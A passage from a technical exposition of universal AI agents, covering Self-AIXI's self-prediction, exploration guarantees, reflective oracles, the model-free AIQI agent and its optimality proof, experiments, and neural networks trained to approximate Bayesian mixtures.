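The agent does not make this visit on purpose, because it sees no benefit in learning about itself. In the two-button box, AIXI tried the doubtful button partly because it planned to use what the press would reveal. Self-AIXI counts such a benefit only if its self-model predicts that it will use the information. In this simple self-model, a success at the fork does not change the predicted choice between safe and risky in the next episode, so the experiment is worth only its expected reward of 0.5.

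An overly optimistic self-model does not last in the same way, because an agent that overestimates how well it will do at the fork goes there, and the results lower its estimate. If the safe action gave a reward of only 0.4, even the initial prediction of 1/2 would send the agent to the fork, where it would learn that it chooses well. Self-prediction thus removes bad habits in the situations the agent visits, but it can preserve a pessimistic belief about a situation if that belief leads the agent to avoid it.

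This is a search shortcut because the agent uses a stored prediction of its own choice instead of working out the best one. Its world model is accurate, so more data about the payments would not help. A planner that looked two steps ahead would solve the game at once.

A designer could at least find this fault easily, by querying the self-model about the fork and seeing the prediction of 1/2. Self-AIXI keeps its self-model separate from its world model, so people can analyse the self-model on its own. Catt and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, but add that it no longer holds if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian mixture.

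### The original optimality claim

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. The expected gap between the best value under the mixture environment, $V^*_\xi$, and Self-AIXI's value, $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$, tends to zero along the histories that Self-AIXI generates. A further result extends this to the true environment, if the agent's world model also becomes accurate about what would happen under AIXI's policy.

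In the game with the fork, the agent's loss of 0.4 never shrinks. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class $\mathcal{P}$ and that a technical condition Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy" holds.

The technical condition concerns how far the value the agent predicts for itself falls short of the best possible value. As the proof uses it, the largest shortfall after any available action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the average shortfall after the actions the agent actually takes, where $1+\alpha$ is less than $1/\gamma$. Suppose each episode of the game lasts two steps, with the reward on the second, and $\gamma=0.9$. After the safe action, the shortfall is the 0.4 that the agent will lose in each later episode, which comes to 0.17 after discounting. After the risky action, the agent also expects to lose 0.5 at the fork,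 which raises the shortfall to 0.22. The ratio is 1.29, so the condition fails, because it requires a ratio below 1.11.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds apart from some exotic exceptions. It fails in the game, which has a single known environment and two decisions, and the same calculation shows that it fails for every discount factor.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, criticised both assumptions. He pointed out that Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class that contains the agent's own policy, which they had themselves listed as a limitation. He also argued that the technical condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and illustrated this with "sink or swim", an example suggested by someone writing as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown.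 Once in the water, it could choose to swim or to sink. If it is unsure which it will choose, it may never jump in, and so may never find out that it would swim. The condition in effect assumes that the agent already knows, before its first jump, that it would swim.

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one, that the agent starts out almost certain of both the true environment and its own policy. He stated a theorem that such an agent is nearly optimal, but has since marked it as broken because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take.

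Catt and colleagues also claimed that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally wherever some policy in its class can do so. This result needs another assumption about the self-model, which is that the value the agent predicts for itself eventually becomes nearly as high as that of the successful policies. They had not found any interesting classes in which all the assumptions hold.

Even without these gaps, the main theorem would show only that Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI expect the red button to lead to hell, a Self-AIXI agent with the same prior has no reason to press it either.

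### Grain of truth and reflective oracles

A self-model, like a world model, needs a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's policy must have positive weight in $\zeta$. This is harder to arrange for a self-model. Catt and colleagues note that a designer can add the mixture environment $\xi$ to its own class without changing the mixture, because mixing $\xi$ with itself gives $\xi$ again. But adding the policy $\pi_S$ to $\mathcal{P}$ changes $\zeta$, which changes the values of actions, so the agent may choose different actions and no longer follow the policy that the designer added.

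Game theorists have known a version of this problem since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about one another during a repeated game. The players learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives positive weight to what the others actually do. But what each player does depends on its beliefs about the others, who are forming beliefs about it. The condition holds trivially if each player considers only one strategy for each opponent, taken from a Nash equilibrium (where no player gains by changing strategy alone), though the players then have nothing to learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how later work produced several impossibility results and only small classes that satisfy the condition.

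Self-prediction also leads to a computational paradox. An ordinary program that predicts its own output and then outputs the opposite cannot always predict correctly.

A reflective oracle avoids the paradox with randomness. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", including questions about programs that consult the oracle. Its answer must be right when the probability is above or below $p$, but may be random when the probability equals $p$ exactly. Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle indicates. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

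Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy. The class also contains a best strategy for every reasonable prior over the class, so agents that reason about each other can all belong to it. They apply the construction to self-prediction and obtain an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers the question Catt and colleagues left open.

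Some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that a version of AIXI built on such an oracle therefore has an algorithm that can stop at any time and return its current guess. No one has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm without allowing approximately optimal actions. The algorithm would still be far too slow to use, and the model assumes unlimited computation.

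In the game with the fork, the agent keeps taking the safe action even with a grain of truth. Suppose $\mathcal{P}$ contains four equally weighted policies, two that always take the safe action and two that toss a coin between safe and risky. In each pair, one policy would take the good path at the fork and the other the bad path. The agent values the risky action at 0.5, so it always takes the safe one, and it would take the good path if it ever reached the fork. Its own policy is therefore in the class, with a weight of 1/4. After twenty episodes, the coin-tossing policies have less than a millionth of the weight, so the self-model predicts the agent's behaviour almost perfectly. But the two policies in each pair gave the same probability to everything the agent did, so they remain equally likely and the risky action is still worth 0.5.

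The grain-of-truth guarantee covers the histories that the agent generates, so the agent also has to reach the fork to correct a belief about it.

### Adding random exploration

Kim and Lee add exploration to Self-AIXI. Their agent takes the action with the highest predicted value with probability $1-\tau$, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. They prove, without the technical condition, that if the agent has a grain of truth for both the world and its own policy, its value eventually stays within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the true environment. This is a higher standard than matching AIXI's performance, and the agent can meet it because random exploration can correct a dogmatic belief about the world as well as a mistaken belief about the agent itself.

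In the game, let $\tau=0.1$. The agent takes the risky action by chance in 5% of episodes, so it reaches the fork after about twenty episodes on average. There it takes the good path with probability 0.95, which raises the prediction to 0.75 and breaks the habit. If a random action sends it down the bad path instead, the prediction falls to 0.25, and the agent needs two later successes to raise it above 0.6. It will eventually get them, because random actions keep bringing it back to the fork.

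The agent never stops exploring, and this has a cost. In the long run it takes the risky action in 95% of episodes and the good path in 95% of its visits to the fork, so it earns

$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.6\approx0.93$$

per episode. The best possible is 1, and the stuck agent earned 0.6. With $\tau=0.01$, the long-run income rises to 0.993, but the first visit to the fork takes about 200 episodes. This is why Kim and Lee's guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ that depends on the exploration rate.

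Correction takes longer if the self-model starts with a bad record. Suppose the agent inherits the history of an earlier, less capable version of itself, which visited the fork ten times and took the good path twice. The predicted probability of taking the good path starts at $2.5/11\approx0.23$, and the agent needs eleven successes in a row to raise it above 0.6. With $\tau=0.1$, that takes more than 200 episodes on average, even though the agent would choose well on almost every visit from the start.

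The theorem sets no practical limit on the delay. It relies on every sequence of actions having some chance of occurring, so the agent's predictions must become accurate even for plans it would not choose. With two actions and $\tau=0.1$, a given ten-action sequence may have a probability as low as $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion.

Random exploration also makes the agent partly right to distrust itself. Suppose the swim between the islands takes ten strokes, and at each stroke the agent can either swim or sink. An agent that explores with $\tau=0.1$ has a 5% chance of sinking at every stroke, so it survives only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its crossings. It may be right not to jump, although the same agent without random actions could cross safely. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 raises the survival rate to about 95%.

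*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a later analysis of Self-AIXI, points out that the agent must also explore enough to collect correct data for its world model.

### When an agent is right to distrust itself

A designer could remove the pessimistic habit by making the agent plan on the assumption that it will carry out its plans. AIXI does this, but the assumption can be false. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. A robot that plans like AIXI would keep returning to such rooms, each time expecting to behave properly.

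The numbers from the game also apply here. Suppose that work in the radioactive room gives a reward of 1 if the robot acts correctly and 0 otherwise, that radiation makes it fail half the time, and that work elsewhere gives 0.6. If the robot's history records the actions it carried out, a planner learns that every correct action gave a reward of 1. It values the room at 1, goes in and gets 0.5 on average. Self-AIXI learns that it acts correctly in that room only half the time, so it values the room at 0.5 and takes the other job. The prediction of 1/2 was an error that reduced its reward at the fork in the game, but here it is accurate.

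Wyeth sees a trade-off. An agent that trusts its plans avoids the problem of the islands but cannot learn that something interferes with its actions, while a self-predicting agent can learn this but may distrust itself without reason.

Interference can even help the agent learn. Wyeth considers an agent in which a fault occasionally replaces the chosen action with another, so that every action always has a fixed minimum chance of occurring. He argues that if the environment, the agent and the fault are all computable with the help of a reflective oracle, the agent's value estimates become accurate for every action. The fault then has the same effect as deliberate exploration.

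### One model for both self and world, and longer plans

Self-AIXI treats its beliefs about itself and about the world as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that use a single model to predict both their observations and their own actions. Such an "embedded" agent models itself as part of the world it predicts, so its own actions can be evidence about its surroundings. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

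Predicting actions and observations with one model can make simple facts harder to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. They show that for some sequences of actions, a universal predictor of the combined sequence of actions and observations never fully learns this rule. This can happen because the predictor's class may contain no program that can generate the actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent that uses this predictor would ever take such actions. They also prove that rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

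Reflective oracles remove the difficulty because they let the agent's hypotheses cover its own actions. Wyeth argues that it then makes little difference whether the agent uses one model or two. Each approach assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns, so with either one the agent can learn whether it is part of its world.

Planning further ahead before relying on self-prediction does not guarantee success either. Suppose that in a longer version of the game, the risky action leads to ten forks in a row, and the agent earns 1 only if it takes the good path at every one. An agent that plans ten actions ahead can plan the risky action and its choices at the first nine forks, but it uses its self-model to predict its choice at the last. It predicts the good path there with probability 1/2, so it values the whole route at 0.5 and takes the safe action,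 which earns 0.6.

Planning eleven actions ahead would solve this game, but adding an eleventh fork would bring the problem back. For any fixed planning depth, a game with enough forks leaves the last choice to the self-model. The agent never starts along the route, so it never learns that it would have finished.

### Experiments with self-prediction

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in small domains with MC-Self-AIXI, a version of MC-AIXI-CTW that replaces the random rollouts with predictions of its own search's decisions. Veness and colleagues had tried essentially the same learned rollout policy in the Cheese Maze, and Catt and colleagues have now published scores for it in five domains.

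Each agent ran once in each domain for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps. For comparison, the last column shows what Veness and colleagues' agent earned after longer training and, in some domains, with many more simulations.

| Domain | Random rollouts | Self-predicted rollouts | Earlier agent after longer training |
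|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 | not on the same scale |

Self-prediction made a large difference in the first three domains. In the 4×4 grid, the agent with random rollouts earned nothing over the last 2,000 steps, while the self-predicting agent matched the earlier agent's score. Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker. They say the self-predicting agent approached optimal performance in the other three domains. That is generous for Tiger, where it earned less than half the earlier agent's score. The results come from one run per domain, so they don't show how much the scores vary by chance.

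These results support the claim that an agent can learn useful habits from its own decisions and that the habits save computation. They are weaker evidence about Self-AIXI as defined, because MC-Self-AIXI still builds a search tree and compares different actions at later steps. Catt and colleagues leave non-trivial approximations of the full agent to future work. Kim and Lee ran experiments on AIQI but not on their exploring version of Self-AIXI.

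The experiments also gave the agents little opportunity to get stuck. Both agents took random actions with a probability that started at 20% and fell by 0.1% of its current value at every step, which adds up to about 200 random actions per run, nearly all in the first half. In the game with the fork, that would almost certainly be enough to break the habit. The tree search would break it even sooner, since 500 simulations easily reach a choice only two steps away. A test for self-confirming habits would have to remove the random actions and place the decisive choice beyond the part of the tree the search explores.

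## Predicting returns without a world model

Self-AIXI replaces planning with predictions of its own behaviour, but it still needs a world model to predict the return from that behaviour. AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, drops the world model too. Kim and Lee introduced it in February 2026 and published it in August at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. At every step, the agent predicts the return from each available action and usually takes the one with the highest predicted return. These predictions are search shortcuts, and AIQI has no planner to check them against. Kim and Lee prove that it still becomes nearly optimal, provided it learns from its own behaviour.

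### Forerunners of AIQI

Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, estimated values with data compressors. A compressor gives short codes to data it treats as likely, so any compressor implies a set of probabilities. For each action, their method collects the states that preceded each possible return. To value action $a$ in state $s$, it works backwards with Bayes' rule to the probability of each return $z$:

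$$\Pr(z\mid s,a)=\frac{\Pr(s\mid z,a)\,\Pr(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}\Pr(s\mid z',a)\,\Pr(z'\mid a)}.$$

Suppose half of all presses of a red button led to a return of 1 and the other half to a return of 0. A lamp was on before 90% of the presses that led to 1 and 20% of those that led to 0. If the lamp is on now, the agent can calculate, without simulating anything, that the probability of a return of 1 is $0.45/(0.45+0.10)\approx0.82$, which is also the value of pressing red.

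Veness and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Agents that used Lempel–Ziv, a general-purpose file-compression algorithm, averaged −0.09 at the end of training, about level with the computer opponent. Agents that counted patches of the image averaged 3.29, and agents that predicted pixels by logistic regression averaged −17.87. With a stronger model related to context tree weighting, the method learned to play Pong almost optimally.

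The researchers then used that stronger model to simulate future screens for a tree search. The best search agent never scored above −14 in Pong, and it did no better than random play in Q\*bert and Freeway. It also used orders of magnitude more computation. One likely reason for the poor scores is that a simulation feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors compound, whereas a return predictor makes a single prediction about the whole stretch. The learned shortcut clearly beat planning with the same imperfect model in these games, but Veness and colleagues consider it premature to generalise from this result.

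They proved that the estimates converge to the true values for a fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process, where the agent sees the full state. The proof doesn't cover the Pong agents, because they kept changing their policy as they learned.

Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter introduced in 2009, starts from the full history instead of a given state. The agent searches for a map that compresses its history into a manageable set of states, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to those states. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) describes two ways to score a map. A model-based score adds up the bits needed to describe the states, the rewards and the map itself. It can favour a needlessly large map because it also rewards predicting details irrelevant to value. The model-free score measures only how well the states support estimates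 of value. An agent using this score outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on a version of Pacman.

Some of these agents also overcame limits of context trees. One used suffix trees with loops, which can carry information across long gaps, and solved mazes that standard context-tree methods failed to solve. But Kim and Lee point out that Hutter proved only that every environment has a map that preserves a nearly optimal policy, not that an agent can find the map while also learning to act well.

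### How AIQI learns from late returns

AIQI uses the full history and needs no map. It predicts the discounted return over the next $H$ rewards. It rounds this return down to one of $M$ equally spaced levels, denoted $z_t$, so the predictor has only a finite number of possible values to consider. For example, with $\gamma=0.5$, $H=3$ and $M=10$, rewards of 0.4, 1 and 0 give a return of $0.5\times(0.4+0.5+0)=0.45$, which AIQI rounds down to 0.4.

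The agent doesn't know a return until it has seen all the rewards the return covers. When it chooses its thirteenth action, it has seen twelve rewards. The return from step 10 is complete, since it covers steps 10 to 12, but the returns from steps 11 and 12 depend on future rewards. The agent therefore cannot simply record each return in the history next to its action and use a sequence predictor to predict the next one.

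Kim and Lee solve this by inserting returns only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N=4$, the history that AIQI uses at step 13 contains the returns from steps 1, 5 and 9, all of which are complete. At step 14 it uses another copy of the history, with the returns from steps 2, 6 and 10. AIQI keeps $N$ such copies, each with its own predictor, and rotates through them.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about returns. A hypothesis assigns a probability to every return level, given the action under consideration and the history with its inserted returns. AIQI updates the hypotheses' weights as each return becomes known. It chooses an action in the following steps.

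1. For each available action, ask the predictor whose turn it is for the probabilities of all $M$ return levels.
2. Average the levels using these probabilities, which gives an estimated Q-value for the action.
3. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise pick an action at random.

AIQI uses observations and rewards to predict returns, but it doesn't try to predict the observations and rewards themselves. A hypothesis that predicts returns correctly loses no weight, even if it doesn't model anything else in the world. AIQI is "model-free" in the sense that its design doesn't require it to learn a world model, but a hypothesis may still contain a detailed simulation of the world, since the class can include programs of any kind.

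### The optimality theorem and its price

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. In every environment of the class, with probability 1, the gap between the best possible value and AIQI's value eventually stays within any margin above $\varepsilon$. This holds on the history the agent experiences, whereas the guarantee for Thompson sampling concerns an average over histories. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can be strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. Inq, a randomised agent with a world model, achieved strong asymptotic optimality before AIQI.

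The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's class must contain the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns. These probabilities change over time, because the agent gets higher returns in the same situation after learning to handle it. Some hypothesis in the class must therefore describe in advance how AIQI will improve. AIQI can get a grain of truth from a reflective oracle, as Self-AIXI does.

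The theorem also sets conditions on the four parameters. The table shows these conditions for a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Parameter | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | $\tau\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
| Return levels $M$ | $M\ge10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| Horizon $H$ | $\gamma^H\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 steps |
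| Interval $N$ | $N\ge H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 steps |

The agent therefore needs 104 predictors, and each receives one new return every 104 steps. The agent has to act for 104,000 steps to give each predictor a thousand returns, while a world model could learn from every step.

Learning is even slower for actions that AIQI rarely chooses. With two actions, AIQI takes the one it considers worse about once in 2,000 steps, so a given predictor learns what follows that action about once in 208,000 steps. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 increases that interval to about 2.9 million steps. Predictors that shared what they learned would need less experience, but the definition of AIQI keeps them separate.

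Constant exploration is also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. If one of two buttons destroys the agent, AIQI with $\tau=0.001$ has a 63% chance of pressing it by accident within 2,000 steps, even if its predictions are perfect. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) proves a related result, that asymptotically optimal agents eventually become incapacitated. The thesis proposes an agent that explores only as a human mentor would and asks the mentor for advice less often over time. This agent is not asymptotically optimal, but it outperformed asymptotically optimal agents in a gridworld with traps.

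On the history it generates, AIQI with the same parameters also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value under AIXI's mixture environment. A further theorem shows that several AIQI agents in one environment eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth about the others.

### From accurate returns to good plans

Kim and Lee prove in four steps that an agent that compares only immediate actions ends up with a good long-term policy.

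David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that if a Bayesian predictor gives the truth positive weight, its predictions about the future converge to the true probabilities along the history it observes. AIQI's return predictions therefore become accurate for the policy it is following.

Accurate return predictions give accurate Q-values. Besides prediction error, the only errors are at most $1/M$ from rounding and at most $\gamma^H$ from ignoring rewards beyond the horizon.

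With accurate Q-values, the agent usually picks the action that would be best if it acted as usual afterwards. Kim and Lee call the remaining loss the one-step gap, $\delta_1$. Once prediction errors are negligible, this gap is at most $2/M+2\gamma^H+2\tau$, or 0.006 with the parameters in the table.

The last step bounds the total gap $\delta_\infty$, the difference between the best possible value and AIQI's value. Whatever the agent loses overall, it loses either through its present choice or through later ones, so

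$$\delta_\infty(h)\le\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, after the action for which AIQI's value falls furthest short of the best. Applying the inequality again to the gap on the right, and repeating this $L$ times, gives

$$\delta_\infty(h)\le\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_1(h^{(l)})\big],$$

with $h^{(l)}$ the history $l$ steps later. In the example $L=N-H+1=39$. The first term is below 0.02, since discounting makes anything 39 steps away nearly worthless. The one-step gaps of 0.006 add up to at most 0.06. That leaves 0.02 of the permitted 0.1 for errors in the return predictions.

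This chain follows actions that AIQI might never choose. Predictions about these imagined futures must be accurate too, so AIQI has to explore. The interval $N$ also exceeds the horizon $H$ because the proof follows these futures. The extra 38 steps let it follow one that far without needing any inserted return that is not yet known.

As with the exploring version of Self-AIXI, some of these futures are very improbable. A given sequence of 39 actions may have a probability as low as $0.0005^{39}$. The proof rules out large errors on such a rare path only once the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by less than about $5\times10^{-130}$. No practical agent could reach such accuracy, or check that it had. But this is a worst-case requirement, and an agent may act well long before meeting it.

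### Values learned from another agent's history

The guarantee holds for on-policy learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own policy. In off-policy learning, the agent has to learn a good policy from data that another policy generated. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is self-optimising, meaning that if any policy becomes optimal on the other policy's history, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not self-optimising, even if they allow an error of $\varepsilon$.

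With $H=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their counterexample becomes a small game with a discount factor of 1/2. Each episode has two button presses, with a reward after the second. Pressing A twice gives 1, and pressing A then B gives 0. If the first press is B, the reward is 0.2 whatever the second press is.

AIQI learns by watching a player who chooses the first button at random. After starting with A, this player presses A again only 10% of the time. Episodes that start with A therefore earn 0.1 on average, and those that start with B earn 0.2. AIQI learns both averages correctly, so it prefers to start with B. It also learns that pressing A twice earns 1, so it would press A again if it ever started with A. By starting with B, it earns 0.8 less per episode than it would by pressing A twice.

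From the same history, AIXI would learn which presses lead to which rewards. These facts do not depend on who pressed the buttons, so its planner finds the double A at once. AIQI's estimate of 0.1 depends on both the game's rules and the player's habits, so it is exactly right for the clumsy player but wrong for AIQI. Watching more of the same play only makes AIQI more certain of it. The estimate is a search shortcut because it replaces planning, and a prediction shortcut because it forecasts returns well until the player changes.

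If AIQI takes over the game, its own returns can slowly correct the estimate. Suppose its predictor keeps simple averages and it has watched 1,000 episodes. 500 of them began with A, and 50 of those succeeded. AIQI then needs 63 successes of its own to raise the average for A above 0.2. With $\tau=0.01$, it starts with A at random in one episode out of 200, so the correction takes more than 12,000 episodes. A mixture that included the hypothesis "a different player took over after episode 1,000" could adapt much faster.

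Off-policy methods avoid the problem by changing what the agent learns. Q-learning, the best-known example, updates its estimate of an action's value using the immediate reward plus the discounted value it currently estimates for the best next action, instead of the return that followed. In the button game, it would value a first press of A by assuming a second A, and it could learn this from the clumsy player's record. The model-free score in feature reinforcement learning uses the same kind of target, so Daswani and colleagues could select features for an optimal policy using data from any behaviour. Kim and Lee list this kind of learning as future work on AIQI.

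Training data from a good player can also have gaps. Daswani and colleagues trained a value predictor on Atari games played by a tree search. A perfect player's games don't show how much mistakes reduce the return, so the researchers made the search sometimes choose worse moves.

### Experiments with AIQI-CTW

Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, running each experiment eight times. Both agents had the same horizons. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations per decision in the first two games and 40 in the grid.

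AIQI-CTW did better in all three for the same computing time, because it needs no search to choose an action. Kim and Lee report average rewards only as curves. They ran AIQI-CTW for 100,000 steps but limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 10,000, fewer than it had needed in earlier tests to master the grid or Kuhn poker. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation. The experiment therefore supports a claim about computing time but provides little evidence about which agent learns more from the same experience.

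A separate implementation supports the claim about speed. Noah (2026) reports in *Even better Open-source AIT Software* that his AIQI-CTW runs 5 to 10 times as fast as his MC-AIXI-CTW. He also reports that the latter runs 70 to 140 times as fast as PyAIXI, the code Kim and Lee used as the basis for both their agents. The quality of the programming can therefore affect speed more than the choice between the two designs.

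These experiments don't test the optimality theorem. Kim and Lee used 9 or 13 return levels, but the theorem requires more than 10 for any useful tolerance. They also set the interval $N$ equal to the horizon, because they regard the extra steps as needed only for the proof. The theorem allows this only for a tolerance of at least 5, which guarantees nothing because no gap can exceed 1.

Context trees also don't include the hypothesis the theorem relies on, one that anticipates how the agent will improve. AIQI-CTW began by choosing 99.9% of its actions at random, and most of its choices were random for about the first 7,000 steps. Returns from that period reflect poor play, as the record in the button game does, yet a leaf of a context tree counts them the same as later ones. They make up only about 7% of the data by the end of a run, but they may be nearly all the data the agent has on a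 situation it visited early and then avoided. Kim and Lee kept a minimum exploration rate of 1%, which gives the agent a chance to revisit such situations. Researchers could measure how long the old values persist by moving the goal in the grid after training, or by starting the agent on another player's history.

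## Neural networks trained to imitate universal prediction

MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW calculate their Bayesian mixtures exactly, which restricts them to simple hypotheses such as context trees. A neural network can handle a wider range of patterns if it learns to output a mixture's predictions directly. This is amortised inference, which also allowed the chess network to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without searching. Here it allows the network to predict without updating a weight for each hypothesis. The network learns a heuristic, but under some conditions it gives exactly the right answer.

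### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Each round of training picks a source of data at random, lets it generate a sequence, and adjusts the network's parameters to better predict each symbol from the symbols before it. The error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

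Suppose the sources are the live and dead boxes from the two-button example, and each sequence records whether successive presses of red pay. Of 30,000 training sequences, 10,000 come from live boxes and 20,000 from dead ones. About 21,000 start with a failure: all those from dead boxes and a tenth of those from live ones. The second press pays in about 900 of these 21,000. After a failure, the network therefore minimises its log loss by predicting payment with probability 900/21,000, or 0.043, and it can learn to do this without being told that there are two kinds of box. Bayes' rule gives the same number, since after a failure it puts a weight of 1/21 on the live box, which pays with probability 0.9.

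Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out the general argument in 2019, and Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, give a short version. If source $\nu$ supplies a share $w(\nu)$ of the training sequences, a sequence $x$ turns up with probability $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, which is the Bayesian mixture. The expected log loss of any predictor $\pi$ then splits into two parts:

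$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2 \pi(x)\big] = H(\xi) + D(\xi\,\|\,\pi),\qquad D(\xi\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the same for every predictor. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence $D$ is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\xi$. The mixture is therefore the only predictor with the lowest possible loss. Predicting one symbol at a time with it amounts to Bayesian updating:

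$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid x_{<t})\;\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new sequence only through in-context learning, which means changes in its internal activity as it processes the sequence.

The argument assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent the mixture, training finds the right parameters, the test sequences come from the same distribution as the training sequences, and data is unlimited. With a finite sample, the predictor with the lowest loss copies the sample's frequencies. The loss does not constrain the network's predictions on sequences that never occur in training. In the example, red never gives a reward of 0.4, so the network could predict anything after a 0.4 reward from red.

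Large language models do not fully meet these conditions. Genewein and colleagues cite a test by Falck and colleagues of a property that every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data carries no information. If such a predictor gives the next press a 0.3 chance of paying and then generates its own continuations, its predictions for the tenth press must average 0.3 across those continuations. The test found systematic violations of this property in models that were state of the art at the time.

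### Meta-trained networks compared with exact Bayesian agents

It is easiest to check whether training reaches the Bayesian solution when the problem is small enough to solve exactly. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on ten prediction tasks, such as estimating the bias of a coin, and four tasks in which the agent has to discover the reward rates of two buttons. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used new coins or buttons. They trained the prediction networks to minimise log loss and the button-pressing networks to maximise reward.

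After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the exact Bayesian agents, including in how much they explored in the button tasks. The optimal policy for these tasks comes from a lengthy calculation of how much each button is worth trying, and the networks gave nearly the same results without planning. They had learned a shortcut that replaced search and was close to exact on the tasks they were trained for.

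The researchers also compared the agents' internal states. They trained a second network to translate the LSTM's state into the exact agent's state, and the translated state led to very similar output. Translating in the other direction often worked less well, probably because the LSTM kept information it did not need. For example, an exact predictor for a coin only has to store the number of heads and tails so far, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The LSTM may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case the exact agent's state is not enough to determine the LSTM's.

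Matching states are weak evidence unless the outputs also match. Even untrained networks had states that translated well in the button tasks, and Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because a large random network stores its whole input history in its activity.

Designers do not always want a Bayes-optimal agent. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that such an agent considers only the expected return, so it is indifferent to risk, and that it does not act differently when it recognises that it lacks knowledge. Changes to the training procedure made agents sensitive to both risk and their own lack of knowledge. The ideal a network approaches therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data.

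Genewein and colleagues also review a harder test with coins whose bias changes at unannounced times. Trained networks came within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's total loss over 256 tosses. A network trained on one pattern of changes learned the prior implied by its training data, so it did worse on another pattern, just as the exact algorithm for the first pattern would.

### Training on random programs

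If the training sources are random computer programs, the network approaches Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) pursued this idea in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Feeding random bits to a universal machine produces each output with exactly its probability under the universal prior, so samples are easy to generate in principle. In practice, some programs never stop and others are too long, so the researchers limited the programs' length, running time and output. They proved that the limited version approaches the universal prior as the limits grow.

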